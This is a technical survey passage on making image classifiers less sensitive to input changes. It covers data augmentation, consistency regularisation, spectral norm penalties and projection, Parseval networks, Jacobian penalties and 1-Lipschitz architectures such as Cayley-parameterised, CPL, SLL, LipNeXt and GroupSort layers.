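Simard and colleagues wanted to avoid training on many distorted copies because the copies are so similar that the network learns slowly from them. In a test with a one-input function that is flat in three places, tangent propagation needed 1,300 passes through the training set, while training on extra points needed 8,000. Each pass of tangent propagation also required less computation, making it about ten times faster overall.

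A tangent is a straight line, but the augmented copies of a picture usually lie on a curve. Shifting the one-pixel stripes by two pixels restores the original picture, while following the tangent for two pixels leads to a point at a distance of 64 from the original. Dao and colleagues found that applying their approximation to LeNet's input, which amounts to tangent propagation, could give accuracy close to that without augmentation. Applying it at a later layer kept 92 per cent of the gain from augmentation and saved 30 per cent of the computation.

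### How many copies training needs

In practice, training estimates the expected loss from a limited number of random copies. Balestriero, Misra and LeCun, in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022), measured how many copies a good estimate needs. A shift, rotation or zoom replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the original pixels, so they could calculate the mean and covariance of the copies exactly. For example, the average of randomly shifted copies is the original picture blurred by the distribution of the shifts. For a linear model with squared error, the mean and covariance give the exact expected loss, which is again the loss at the mean copy plus the variance of the outputs.

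They then compared sampled losses with the exact one. For a simple 64-by-64 picture under random shifts, an accurate estimate required between 1,000 and 10,000 copies. Copies of different pictures partly substitute for each other, but a linear model with thousands of MNIST digits still needed at least 50 copies of each.

The shortage matters most when there are few training images. With 100 MNIST digits and mild rotations, shifts and zooms, a linear classifier trained on ten extra copies per digit reached 45.8 per cent accuracy, and one trained on the exact expected loss reached 55.8 per cent. With 10,000 digits, their accuracies differed by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Training can therefore apply a noisy version of the variance penalty even if the augmentation is well chosen.

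### Penalising differences between copies directly

Consistency regularisation adds the penalty explicitly. The training loss on the original images gains a term such as

λ E[(w·φ(t) − w·φ(x))²],

where λ sets its strength. This term penalises the shift in the mean score as well as the variance, unless it compares two random copies instead, which leaves only the variance. No labels enter it, so unlabelled photographs can be used as well. When it acts on scores, as here, it also keeps its full strength when the classifier is confident.

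*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares consistency regularization with ordinary training on augmented copies. Its main theorem concerns linear regression with d inputs, N examples and label noise of variance σ², where the augmentation changes d_aug dimensions of the inputs without changing the correct answer. Under a strict consistency constraint, the expected excess error is (d − d_aug)σ²/N. Training on the copies gives (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the augmentation.

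In one example, d is 30, N is 50 and σ² is 1. If the augmentation changes 25 irrelevant inputs, the consistency constraint gives an excess error of 5/50 = 0.1. Training on the augmented copies gives an excess error between 0.1 and 0.6.

The decomposition explains why d′ varies. If each copy only flips the sign of an irrelevant input, that input averages to zero and least squares gives it no weight. If each copy doubles the input instead, the average is 1.5 times the original. The input can then still fit noise in the labels, and the variance penalty only shrinks its weight. A strict consistency constraint removes the weight in both cases.

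Experiments in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* support the theorem. With 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images, the consistency penalty gave higher accuracy than training on augmented copies, and the advantage was larger with fewer copies per image. Adding the penalty to FixMatch, a method that also learns from unlabelled images, raised accuracy from 67.7 to 71.2 per cent with 5,000 unlabelled images. But accuracy fell when each copy went through ten random transformations, probably because some copies no longer matched their labels.

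The advantage over augmentation may disappear in other settings. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports that augmentation, a penalty of suitable strength and a network with built-in invariance all reached similar final accuracy. With squared error, the network with built-in invariance converged to the same solution as augmentation, but augmentation required four times as many training examples.

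### Which changes each method limits

| Method | What it reduces | Changes covered | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on augmented copies | Variance, weighted by the loss's curvature | Sampled transformations | Training images |
| Training with small input noise | Average squared slope | All directions | Training images |
| Tangent propagation | Squared slope along tangents | Chosen transformations, if small | Training images |
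| Consistency regularisation | Squared differences between copies | Sampled transformations | Training images, labelled or not |
| Lipschitz constraint | Largest possible slope | All directions | All inputs |

A Lipschitz constraint limits how quickly the score can change in every direction, including the directions that distinguish one class from another. Suppose a cat has the pixels (0.6, 0.4), a dog has (0.4, 0.6), and the augmentation adds the same amount to both pixels. A score proportional to the difference between the pixels has zero variance under this augmentation, however steep it is, so the variance penalty does not stop training from separating the two animals by a wide margin. But the two images are only 0.28 apart, so if ‖w‖L is at most 1, their scores can differ by at most 0.28, and the average logistic loss on the pair cannot fall below about 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

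Augmentation penalises variance only in the directions it perturbs. If a third pixel has no bearing on the class and the augmentation never changes it, the penalty does not act on its weight. Noise in that pixel can then change the predicted label, so tests on corrupted images need to include corruptions absent from training. A Lipschitz constraint bounds the effect of such noise even if it was absent from training, and the bound also holds for new photographs.

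Augmentation can also suppress useful information. Balestriero and colleagues found that when a picture of a cat shifts at random, the pixels along the cat's outline vary much more than those inside it. The variance penalty therefore discourages a linear model from relying on the outline and favours texture. They suggest this may help explain why some image networks recognise objects more by texture than by shape.

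Bouyahia and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between training and test error. According to this bound, small transformations provide little regularisation, while large ones add bias and make the result more sensitive to the choice of transformations. In experiments, Morisset and colleagues found hardly any increase in bias at the strengths practitioners use, and a marked increase only at unrealistic strengths. They attribute the small increase to the large bias their model already had because it could not represent the true function exactly. The two results are compatible, because an upper bound can grow well before the error does.

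### Why zero variance is the wrong target

A feature map that gives every photograph the same features has zero prediction variance under any augmentation. Its Lipschitz constant is also 0, so a Lipschitz constraint does not rule it out. Training with labels normally does, because a constant prediction has a high training loss. Self-supervised methods, such as contrastive learning, don't use labels and need another way to prevent this outcome, called collapse. In a partial collapse, the features still vary between photographs, but only in a few directions.

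Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, compare the variation between copies with the variation between photographs. Let A be the covariance matrix of the features over the copies of one photograph, averaged over photographs. Let B be the covariance matrix of the average features ψ(x) across photographs. The augmentation thickness in the direction of a predictor w is

θ(w) = wᵀAw / wᵀBw.

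The numerator is the average prediction variance under augmentation, and the denominator is the variance of the mean prediction across photographs. Multiplying all the features by a constant changes neither θ nor their usefulness. If we rescale the features so that B is the identity matrix, A becomes a matrix Θ, whose largest eigenvalue ‖Θ‖ is the greatest thickness in any direction.

Their Theorem E.1 concerns a quantity y that belongs to the whole photograph, such as its class coded as +1 or −1, with mean zero and variance at most 1. Let e be the smallest mean squared error that any predictor of y can achieve from a single copy. Let D be the error of the best linear predictor that uses the average features ψ(x). The first part of the theorem is

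√D ≥ √e − √‖Θ‖.

If one copy does not fully reveal y, features with very little thickness cannot predict y perfectly, even after averaging over all copies. In the proof, the mean squared difference between a linear prediction from a single copy and the prediction from the average features is at most ‖Θ‖. If both D and ‖Θ‖ were very small, a single copy would therefore predict y more accurately than is possible.

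The second part gives the error of the best linear predictor that uses the features of a single copy:

D + aᵀΘ(I + Θ)⁻¹a,

where a contains the weights of the best predictor from the average features. The second term is the cost of variation between copies. With one feature it is a²θ/(1 + θ), so it rises with the thickness if everything else stays the same.

Flower photographs illustrate both parts. Suppose half the flowers are red (y = 1) and half are blue (y = −1), and the augmentation removes all colour from 20 per cent of the copies. Since y can be predicted exactly from a coloured copy but no better than chance from a grey one, e = 0.2. Let the only feature be 1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for grey. Its average over a photograph's copies is 0.8 for a red flower and −0.8 for a blue one, which identifies the colour, so D = 0. The variance between copies is 0.16 and the variance between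 photographs is 0.64, so the thickness is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. The single-copy error is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, the smallest possible.

Removing this variation would make the feature useless. A feature that is the same for the coloured and grey copies of each flower cannot depend on colour, so its error in predicting y is 1. The first part of the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least 0.2, so this bound can be far below the error that too much invariance causes.

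Demirel and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They added a penalty to six self-supervised methods. The penalty grows without limit as the variance of the average features in any one direction approaches zero, so it spreads different photographs apart without requiring copies of the same photograph to agree more closely. For each trained network, they computed features for eight copies of each of 10,000 photographs. They then fitted linear predictors of each class on half of the photographs and measured D on the other half.

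With the added penalty, the average features predicted the classes better for all six methods, but the loss due to variation between copies rose on average. Accuracy still improved, both for linear classifiers and for classifiers that compare a photograph with its nearest neighbours in feature space. In λ-JEPA, the paper's own method, the penalty reduced D for 96 of the 100 classes, while the loss due to variation rose for some classes and fell for others. The gains therefore came from better separation between photographs rather than greater invariance.

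More variation between copies does not help by itself, however. Demirel and colleagues took LeJEPA, one of the six methods, and applied its existing protection against collapse directly to the features. The average cosine similarity between copies of the same photograph fell from 0.96 to 0.73, but the features still varied mainly in a few directions. Accuracy fell from 60.4 to 58.9 per cent with the linear classifier and from 52.4 to 48.1 per cent with the nearest-neighbour classifier.

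## Penalising and normalising weight norms

Training on augmented copies makes a network less sensitive to the changes in those copies, but may do little about other changes. Controlling the weights directly can limit the response to every change. By the composition rule, ‖w‖L is at most ‖w‖ times the product of the spectral norms of the layers in φ. These norms have to stay close to 1 because they multiply. Ten layers with norms of 1.5 have a product of 57.7, which increases the variance bound by a factor of about 3,325 because the bound contains L². With norms of 1.05, the factor is only 2.7.

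### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the Frobenius norms of the K layers to the training loss:

(λ/2) (‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_K‖_F²),

where λ sets the strength. For a linear head with a single output, this is the right quantity. A single weight vector has only one singular value, its length, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are both ‖w‖.

The spectral and Frobenius norms of a weight matrix in φ can differ greatly. For the earlier 512-dimensional rotation, they are 1 and about 22.6. A matrix whose only non-zero entry is 22.6 gets the same Frobenius penalty as the rotation, although it stretches one direction by a factor of 22.6. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms is an upper bound on L, but for ten such rotations in a row it is 3.5 × 10¹³, while the product of their spectral norms is 1.

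Weight decay also shrinks more than it needs to. At each training step, it multiplies all of a layer's singular values by the same factor, slightly below 1. The miniature's matrix A has singular values 3 and 4, so decay that reduces the spectral norm from 4 to 3 also reduces the other value from 3 to 2.25. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, argue that shrinking every direction can lose important information about the input.

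A related technique, weight normalisation, gives every row of a matrix the same length. This fixes the Frobenius norm but not the spectral norm. If 512 rows of length 1 are all identical, the matrix has a spectral norm of 22.6 and computes the same feature 512 times. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that a matrix with fixed row lengths can stretch an input most when its rows all compute the same feature. Training that rewards sensitivity therefore favours using few features, and Miyato and colleagues found this in the early layers of networks trained with weight normalisation.

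### The spectral norm penalty and power iteration

Yoshida and Miyato replaced the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm σ(W), so that training minimises

average loss + (λ/2) (σ(W₁)² + … + σ(W_K)²).

The gradient of σ(W)²/2 is σuvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that W stretches most and u is the direction of Wv. A small step against this gradient lowers only the largest singular value. In the miniature, the penalty would lower the singular value of 4 to 3 before it affected the other one.

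Computing all the singular values at every training step would be slow, so Yoshida and Miyato use power iteration:

1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the estimate of σ(W), and its direction is u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually turns towards the direction with the largest singular value. For the matrix A and a starting vector along (1, 1), the first four estimates are 3.54, 3.78, 3.92 and 3.97. They approach σ(A) = 4 from below because A cannot stretch a unit vector beyond that length. The weights change little between training steps, so the last v is a good starting point for the next step, and Yoshida and Miyato found that one round per step was enough.

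They tested the penalty on four combinations of network and image set, measuring accuracy only on ordinary images, without attacks or added noise. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four cases. For example, a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 reached 69.7 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent with weight decay. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better in two of the four. The size of the gradient of the loss with respect to test images rose along with the gap between training and test accuracy. This correlation supports the idea that sensitivity to the input harms accuracy on new images, but does not prove it.

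### Normalisation and projection

A penalty only discourages large norms, whereas spectral normalisation limits them by replacing W with W/σ(W) throughout training. If the norms are exact, every linear layer has a norm of 1, so the product of the norms is also 1. Miyato and colleagues developed the method for generative adversarial networks, in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. A discriminator that is too sensitive can stop the generator from learning.

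Their experiments measured the quality of the generated images. On CIFAR-10, the inception score, which rewards clear and varied images, was 7.42 with spectral normalisation and 6.84 with weight normalisation (real photographs scored 11.24). These results made the method popular, but they don't measure the robustness of classifiers. Miyato and colleagues also tried multiplying each normalised matrix by a trainable number, which improved the images further but removed the limit on the Lipschitz constant.

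Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, allow each layer any norm up to a limit λ. After every training step, they replace W with

W / max(1, σ(W)/λ).

This leaves W unchanged if its norm is within the limit and otherwise scales it down so that its norm is λ. With K layers, the product of the norms is at most λᴷ. For the matrix A and a limit of 2, the formula halves both singular values, to 1.5 and 2. One could instead clip each singular value at the limit, which gives 2 and 2 and preserves more of the weaker direction.

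Gouk and colleagues tested only accuracy. On CIFAR-100, projection raised the accuracy of VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, from 56.1 to 57.5 per cent. Combined with batch normalisation, which rescales features during training, it raised accuracy from 64.2 to 70.2 per cent. Projection also gave higher accuracy than Yoshida and Miyato's penalty in all eight comparisons on image data, though sometimes by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the limits that worked well were loose. One network on CIFAR-10 had a limit of 4 per layer, which multiplies over 19 layers to about 2.7 × 10¹¹, so better accuracy does not imply a useful bound on variance.

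Power iteration weakens even this guarantee because it underestimates the norm, so dividing by the estimate leaves the layer's norm above the limit. Dividing A by its first estimate, 3.54, would give a norm of 1.13 instead of 1, and the norms of ten such layers would multiply to 3.4. Gouk and colleagues used one round per training step, then ran the iteration to convergence after training and found that some layers exceeded their limit of 4. Miyato and colleagues observed norms of only 1 to about 1.05 during training. For fully connected layers, calculating each norm accurately after training solves the problem, since the bound can then use the true norms.

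Gouk and colleagues also applied projection with two other norms that they could compute exactly. One, the largest row sum of absolute weights, limits how far any feature can move when no pixel changes by more than a given amount. They recommend these norms to anyone who needs a guarantee, although the Euclidean version gave the best accuracy on natural images.

### The norm of a convolution

Convolutional layers cause a larger error. A convolution applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. Yoshida and Miyato reshaped the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and calculated its spectral norm, as did Miyato and colleagues. But this matrix describes the output at a single position, whereas the convolution produces outputs at all positions from overlapping patches.

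Suppose a 3-by-3 kernel blurs a greyscale picture by averaging nine neighbouring pixels. Reshaped into a matrix, the kernel is a single row of nine entries, each 1/9, and has norm 1/3. The blur leaves a uniform picture unchanged, apart from effects at the edges, so the convolution has norm 1. Dividing by the reshaped norm therefore triples the weights and gives a convolution with norm 3. Ten such layers, with ReLUs between them, multiply a uniform bright picture by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, even though the product of their reshaped norms is 1.

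Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, proved that the error can't be larger than this. For a kernel of height h and width w, the convolution's norm is at most √(hw) times the reshaped norm. This is because each pixel belongs to hw patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to hw times the squared length of the picture. Three other ways of reshaping the kernel also give valid bounds, and Singla and Feizi use the smallest of the four.

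In their measurements of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the first layer, which has a 7-by-7 kernel, has a true norm of 15.92 but a reshaped norm of only about 4.1. For the other 16 convolutions that they list, the true norm is between 1.6 and 2.7 times the reshaped norm. By these figures, the product of the reshaped norms over all 17 layers is about two million times smaller than the product of the true norms. Singla and Feizi's bound is too high, by a factor of 1.8 for the first layer and at most about 1.55 for the others. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) gives a bound that is never larger than any of the four. It also covers convolutions that pad the image with zeros, whereas Singla and Feizi derive theirs for edges that wrap around.

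*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) shows how to calculate the exact norm of a convolution with wrap-around edges. Such a convolution turns a wave pattern into another wave of the same frequency. A Fourier transform of the kernel gives a small matrix for each frequency, which describes how the channels mix, and the convolution's norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. Sedghi and colleagues used this result to project convolutions to within a norm limit, which reduced a residual network's CIFAR-10 test error from 6.2 to 5.3 per cent.

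Gouk and colleagues avoid reshaping differently, by running power iteration with the convolution itself in place of W and the transposed convolution in place of Wᵀ. The estimate then converges to the true norm for whatever padding the network uses. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass of one image through the layer, which typically adds a few per cent to the training time.

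### The Parseval penalty

A spectral norm penalty has no effect on small singular values. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, push all the singular values of each hidden layer towards 1 by penalising ‖WWᵀ − I‖², which is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After each ordinary training step, they take one small step on this penalty:

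W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

A singular value s then becomes (1 + β)s − βs³, so values between 0 and 1 rise and values slightly above 1 fall. With β = 0.0003, the setting for the CIFAR experiments, a value of 1.5 falls by only about 0.0006 per step. But training takes many thousands of steps, and Cisse and colleagues found that the singular values in a fully connected network were tightly concentrated around 1. The weights are still only approximately orthogonal, unlike those in layers built to be exactly orthogonal.

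Cisse and colleagues make two further changes to keep the constant near 1. They scale down the output of each convolution to account for overlapping patches, and they replace the residual sum x + g(x) with a weighted average of x and g(x), using learned weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the average, but the ordinary sum does not guarantee this. The last layer has no such constraint, but ordinary weight decay limits its norm ‖w‖ and therefore the product ‖w‖L.

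Near-orthogonal layers also preserve more of the input. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, 0.5 per cent of the dimensions in the fourth layer accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the features. In a Parseval network, this took 56 per cent of the dimensions. (Some loss is unavoidable in layers with fewer outputs than inputs, since, as Luo and colleagues note, such a matrix sends some directions to zero even if its rows are orthonormal.)

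Cisse and colleagues tested robustness to attacks by comparing wide residual networks with and without the Parseval constraints. The attack takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Adversarial training here means training partly on attacked images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, perturbation 1/100 of the image's length | CIFAR-10, about 1/45 | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 1/100 |
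|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 76.6 | 67.2 | 79.7 | 44.6 |
| Parseval | 96.3 | 81.8 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 95.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 56.7 |
| Parseval, adversarial training | 96.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 80.2 | 58.9 |

The Parseval constraints improved accuracy under attack without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. But on CIFAR-10 they helped much less than adversarial training, especially against the larger perturbation, and combining the two was barely better than adversarial training alone. A single-step attack is weak, so a stronger one could lower all the accuracies under attack. Brau and colleagues write that defences without guarantees have often looked effective against known attacks and later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

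### Penalties on the Jacobian

All these methods act on each layer separately, so they may penalise a network for sensitivity it does not have. The earlier network f(x) = ReLU(4x) − ReLU(3x) has a slope of at most 1, but the product of its layer norms is 7.07. Shrinking its weights to reduce the product would also flatten a function that is not steep.

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, instead penalise the spectral norm of the whole network's Jacobian J at each of the N training images:

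average loss + (λ/N) (‖J(x₁)‖ + … + ‖J(x_N)‖).

The Jacobian is too large to write out for every image, but power iteration only needs its products with vectors. For a ReLU network, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record which ReLUs are on.
2. Send a random vector v forward through the same layers, without the biases and with the recorded ReLUs on. The result is Jv.
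3. Scale Jv to length 1 and send it backward through the transposed layers. This gives the next v.
4. Repeat if necessary, and use the factor by which J stretches v as the estimate of its norm.

One round was accurate enough in their tests. The method was somewhat slower than the layer-by-layer penalty for large batches, but around a hundred times faster than calculating the norm analytically.

For a single score, the Jacobian is the gradient, so this penalty reduces the gradient's norm, which determines the variance under small independent noise. With several scores, the spectral norm measures the largest response to a small change of a given size, while the Frobenius norm in Bishop's noise penalty measures the average response. Johansson and colleagues compared penalties on these two norms with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, weight decay and no penalty. They trained five networks for each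 method, using Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

On KMNIST, accuracy was 96.6 per cent with a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm, 96.4 with one on its Frobenius norm, 95.7 with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, 95.6 with weight decay and 94.4 with no penalty. When Johansson and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, accuracy fell by similar amounts for all the methods. They also tried three iterative attacks. The spectral penalty on the Jacobian protected best against two of them on KMNIST, but no method was always best. They chose each penalty's strength to minimise the loss on unaltered images, so stronger penalties might have shown larger differences in robustness.

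They also measured the distance from each image to the nearest change of label along randomly sampled directions. On KMNIST, weight decay gave distances as large as the other methods, but poor protection against attacks. This fits the earlier point that stability in random directions is weak evidence of stability in the worst direction.

A Jacobian penalty acts only at the training images, so, like gradient sampling, it can miss steep sections between them. The methods therefore differ in the bounds they provide as well as in their cost:

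| Method | Extra computation per training step | Bound on the network's constant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Almost none | No preset limit |
| Spectral norm penalty | One round of power iteration per layer | No preset limit |
| Spectral normalisation | One round of power iteration per layer | 1, if the norms are exact |
| Projection | One round of power iteration per layer | λᴷ, if the norms are exact |
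| Parseval update | A few matrix products per layer | About 1 times the last layer's norm |
| Jacobian penalty | An extra pass forward and backward for every image | None away from the training images |

With the first two methods, the product of the final norms still gives a bound after training, but the bound may be too large to be useful.

### When features shrink and weights grow

A penalty on φ alone may not change the predictions or their variance, because training can shrink the features and enlarge w to match, which makes the penalty almost vanish. Similar rescaling is possible between layers inside φ. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 does not change the output, because a ReLU preserves positive scaling.

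Penalising both parts prevents this escape. If φ is a single layer with norm a and w has norm b, then

(λ/2)(a² + b²) ≥ λab,

with equality when a = b. However training divides the scale between φ and w, the penalty is at least proportional to the product ab, which bounds ‖w‖L.

This control weakens with depth, because the penalty adds the norms while the bound multiplies them. For K layers whose norms have product P, the smallest possible sum of squares is K × P^(2/K). If the norms of ten layers, including the head, all rise from 1 to 1.5, the penalty rises from 10 to 22.5, a factor of 2.25, but the variance bound rises by a factor of 3,325. Gouk and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason for using a hard limit on each layer.

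Batch normalisation also allows weight norms to shrink without changing the function the network computes. It divides each feature by its standard deviation over a batch of images and multiplies it by a learned number γ. If the weights before it shrink by a factor of 10, so does the standard deviation, and the output stays the same. Gouk and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Twan van Laarhoven that weight decay therefore has no regularising effect on such layers and only changes the effective learning rate. The same argument applies to a spectral norm penalty on those weights.

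After training, batch normalisation uses a fixed standard deviation for each feature, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across features. For example, a feature with a γ of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a constant of at least 100. Gouk and colleagues include this factor in their projection. Constraining only the convolutions can still improve accuracy, as Sedghi and colleagues found in a network with batch normalisation, but the improvement does not show that L has fallen.

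### Smaller scores and smaller margins

Even a genuine reduction in ‖w‖L does not necessarily make labels more stable. Suppose a network has ten layers, including the head, each with norm 1.5, and a photograph has a margin of 10. The product of the norms is 57.7, so by the formula M/(√2 L), the label cannot change under perturbations shorter than 10/(√2 × 57.7), or about 0.12. Dividing every layer's weights by 1.5, and adjusting the biases to match, reduces the product to 1. It also reduces the margin to 0.17, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.12.

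The constraint can help because it stops training from lowering the loss just by scaling up the weights. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so training on this photograph barely changes the network. At a margin of 0.17, the loss is 0.61. Once the network has reached its Lipschitz limit, training can lower that loss only by finding a function with larger margins for the same Lipschitz constant, which makes labels steadier.

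A limit can also be too tight for the task. Gouk and colleagues trained small networks on points from the curve sin(x) + cos(19x)/5, which combines a slow wave with a slope of at most 1 and a smaller, faster wave with a slope of up to 3.8. With a limit of 1 per layer, the networks did not follow even the slow wave, although a function with Lipschitz constant 1 could do so exactly. Gouk and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. At somewhat higher limits, the networks followed the slow wave but not the fast one. This is desirable if the fast wave is noise, but not if it distinguishes classes.

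## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

Penalties and normalisation reduce a network's Lipschitz constant, but some of these methods set no limit in advance and others can slightly exceed the limit they set. The alternative is to build φ entirely from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, whatever their parameter values. By the composition rule, L is then at most 1, and the variance of the score under independent Gaussian noise is at most ‖w‖²σ². It is harder to keep these layers from shrinking distances too much, which would shrink the scores along with the variance and leave the labels no more stable.

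### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

Brau and colleagues use the term parameterisation for methods in which training adjusts a matrix θ of free parameters and a fixed formula turns θ into weights with a spectral norm of at most 1. Many of these formulas produce orthogonal matrices. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I. Then ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖², so Q preserves the length of every vector.

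One such formula is the Cayley transform. It first subtracts the transpose, B = θ − θᵀ, so that Bᵀ = −B. It then computes

Q = (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹.

Suppose θ has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 5). Then:

1. B has the rows (0, −2) and (2, 0).
2. I + ½B has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1).
3. I − ½B has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (½, −½) and (½, ½).
4. The product Q has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter-turn.

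The two-pixel photograph (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1), which has the same length. Replacing the 2 in θ with b makes Q a rotation by 2 arctan(b/2), so gradient descent can change b freely without breaking the constraint. But no finite b gives a half-turn. Luo and colleagues point out that the Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, including the half-turn and all reflections.

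The matrix exponential, I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …, also turns B into an orthogonal matrix. In this example the result is a rotation by b radians, so b = 2 gives about 115 degrees and b = π gives the half-turn. The exponential still cannot produce a reflection.

Both formulas slow down training because every step must compute and differentiate through them. After training, Q can be computed once and stored, so a fully connected layer runs as fast as an ordinary one. AOL, a formula that needs less computation, divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ. It turns the miniature's matrix A, with 3 and 4 on the diagonal, into the identity. In general, AOL guarantees a norm of at most 1 but not exact orthogonality.

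### Convolutions and residual layers

A convolution with wrap-around edges is orthogonal if the small matrix that mixes its channels is orthogonal at every frequency, because the Fourier transform preserves lengths when suitably scaled. A layer can therefore transform its input to frequency space, use the Cayley transform to make the matrix at each frequency orthogonal, multiply the input by these matrices, and transform back. The resulting kernel is usually as large as the image, so the layer multiplies in frequency space even after training, which requires two Fourier transforms per layer.

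Residual layers need a different construction, because the ordinary sum x + g(x) can double a difference even if g has constant 1. The CPL layer, by Laurent Meunier and colleagues, subtracts a particular kind of g instead:

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀPW, where P is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀPW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The Jacobian is also symmetric, so its spectral norm is at most 1.

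The SLL layer replaces CPL's single divisor ‖W‖² with a separate divisor for each neuron, the sum of the absolute values in that neuron's row of WWᵀ. With W = A and b = 0, the SLL divisors are 9 and 16, and the layer turns the photograph (1, 1) into (−1, −1). CPL divides by 16 for both neurons and gives (−0.125, −1), which shrinks the first pixel to an eighth of its original magnitude. SLL also needs no power iteration, so its guarantee can't fail because a norm was underestimated.

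### Training along the set of orthogonal matrices

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) stores the orthogonal matrix Q itself instead of computing it from free parameters. An ordinary gradient step would make Q slightly non-orthogonal, so the method removes the part of the gradient that would do this and turns the rest into a small matrix Δ with Δᵀ = −Δ. It then replaces Q with Q exp(Δ), which is orthogonal because Q and exp(Δ) both are.

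The learning rate keeps Δ small, so the first few terms of the exponential series are enough. When Δ has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use I + Δ + Δ²/2. For example, if Δ has the rows (0, −0.03) and (0.03, 0), multiplying by I + Δ alone would stretch every vector by 0.045 per cent, and 10,000 such steps would stretch it about 90-fold. Adding Δ²/2 reduces the stretch over 10,000 steps to 0.1 per cent. To remove the remaining error, Hu and colleagues replace Q with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

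Hu and colleagues also avoid convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution with a small kernel and wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if the kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of the features by one position in each direction, leaves the rest in place, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the features at each position. This design let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier 1-Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

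### Why ReLU wastes part of the limit

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, objected that limiting the product of layer norms rules out even very simple functions. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights into the two neurons (1 and −1) and the weights out of them (1 and 1) each have spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Scaling the weights down to make this product 1 changes the network's output to |x|/2.

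They proved that no other ReLU network does better when the norm of a layer is its largest row sum of absolute weights. If a network computes a function of one variable and its layer norms have product k, the sizes of all the changes in the function's slope and of its slopes at the two ends add up to at most 2k. For |x|, this total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k must be at least 2. For a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns, the total is 22, so k must be at least 11, although the true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

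Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, used the gradient to explain the problem for spectral norms. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the score by multiplying back through the layers from the output. A layer with norm at most 1 cannot lengthen the gradient, and a ReLU zeroes the components that belong to inactive neurons. A network with slope 1 almost everywhere must keep the gradient's full length at every step, so every neuron that affects the output must always be active, which makes the network linear.

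Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation function that divides the features into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| in three steps:

1. Multiply x by 1/√2 and −1/√2.
2. Sort the two results, which gives −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2.
3. Multiply these by −1/√2 and 1/√2 and add them, which gives |x|.

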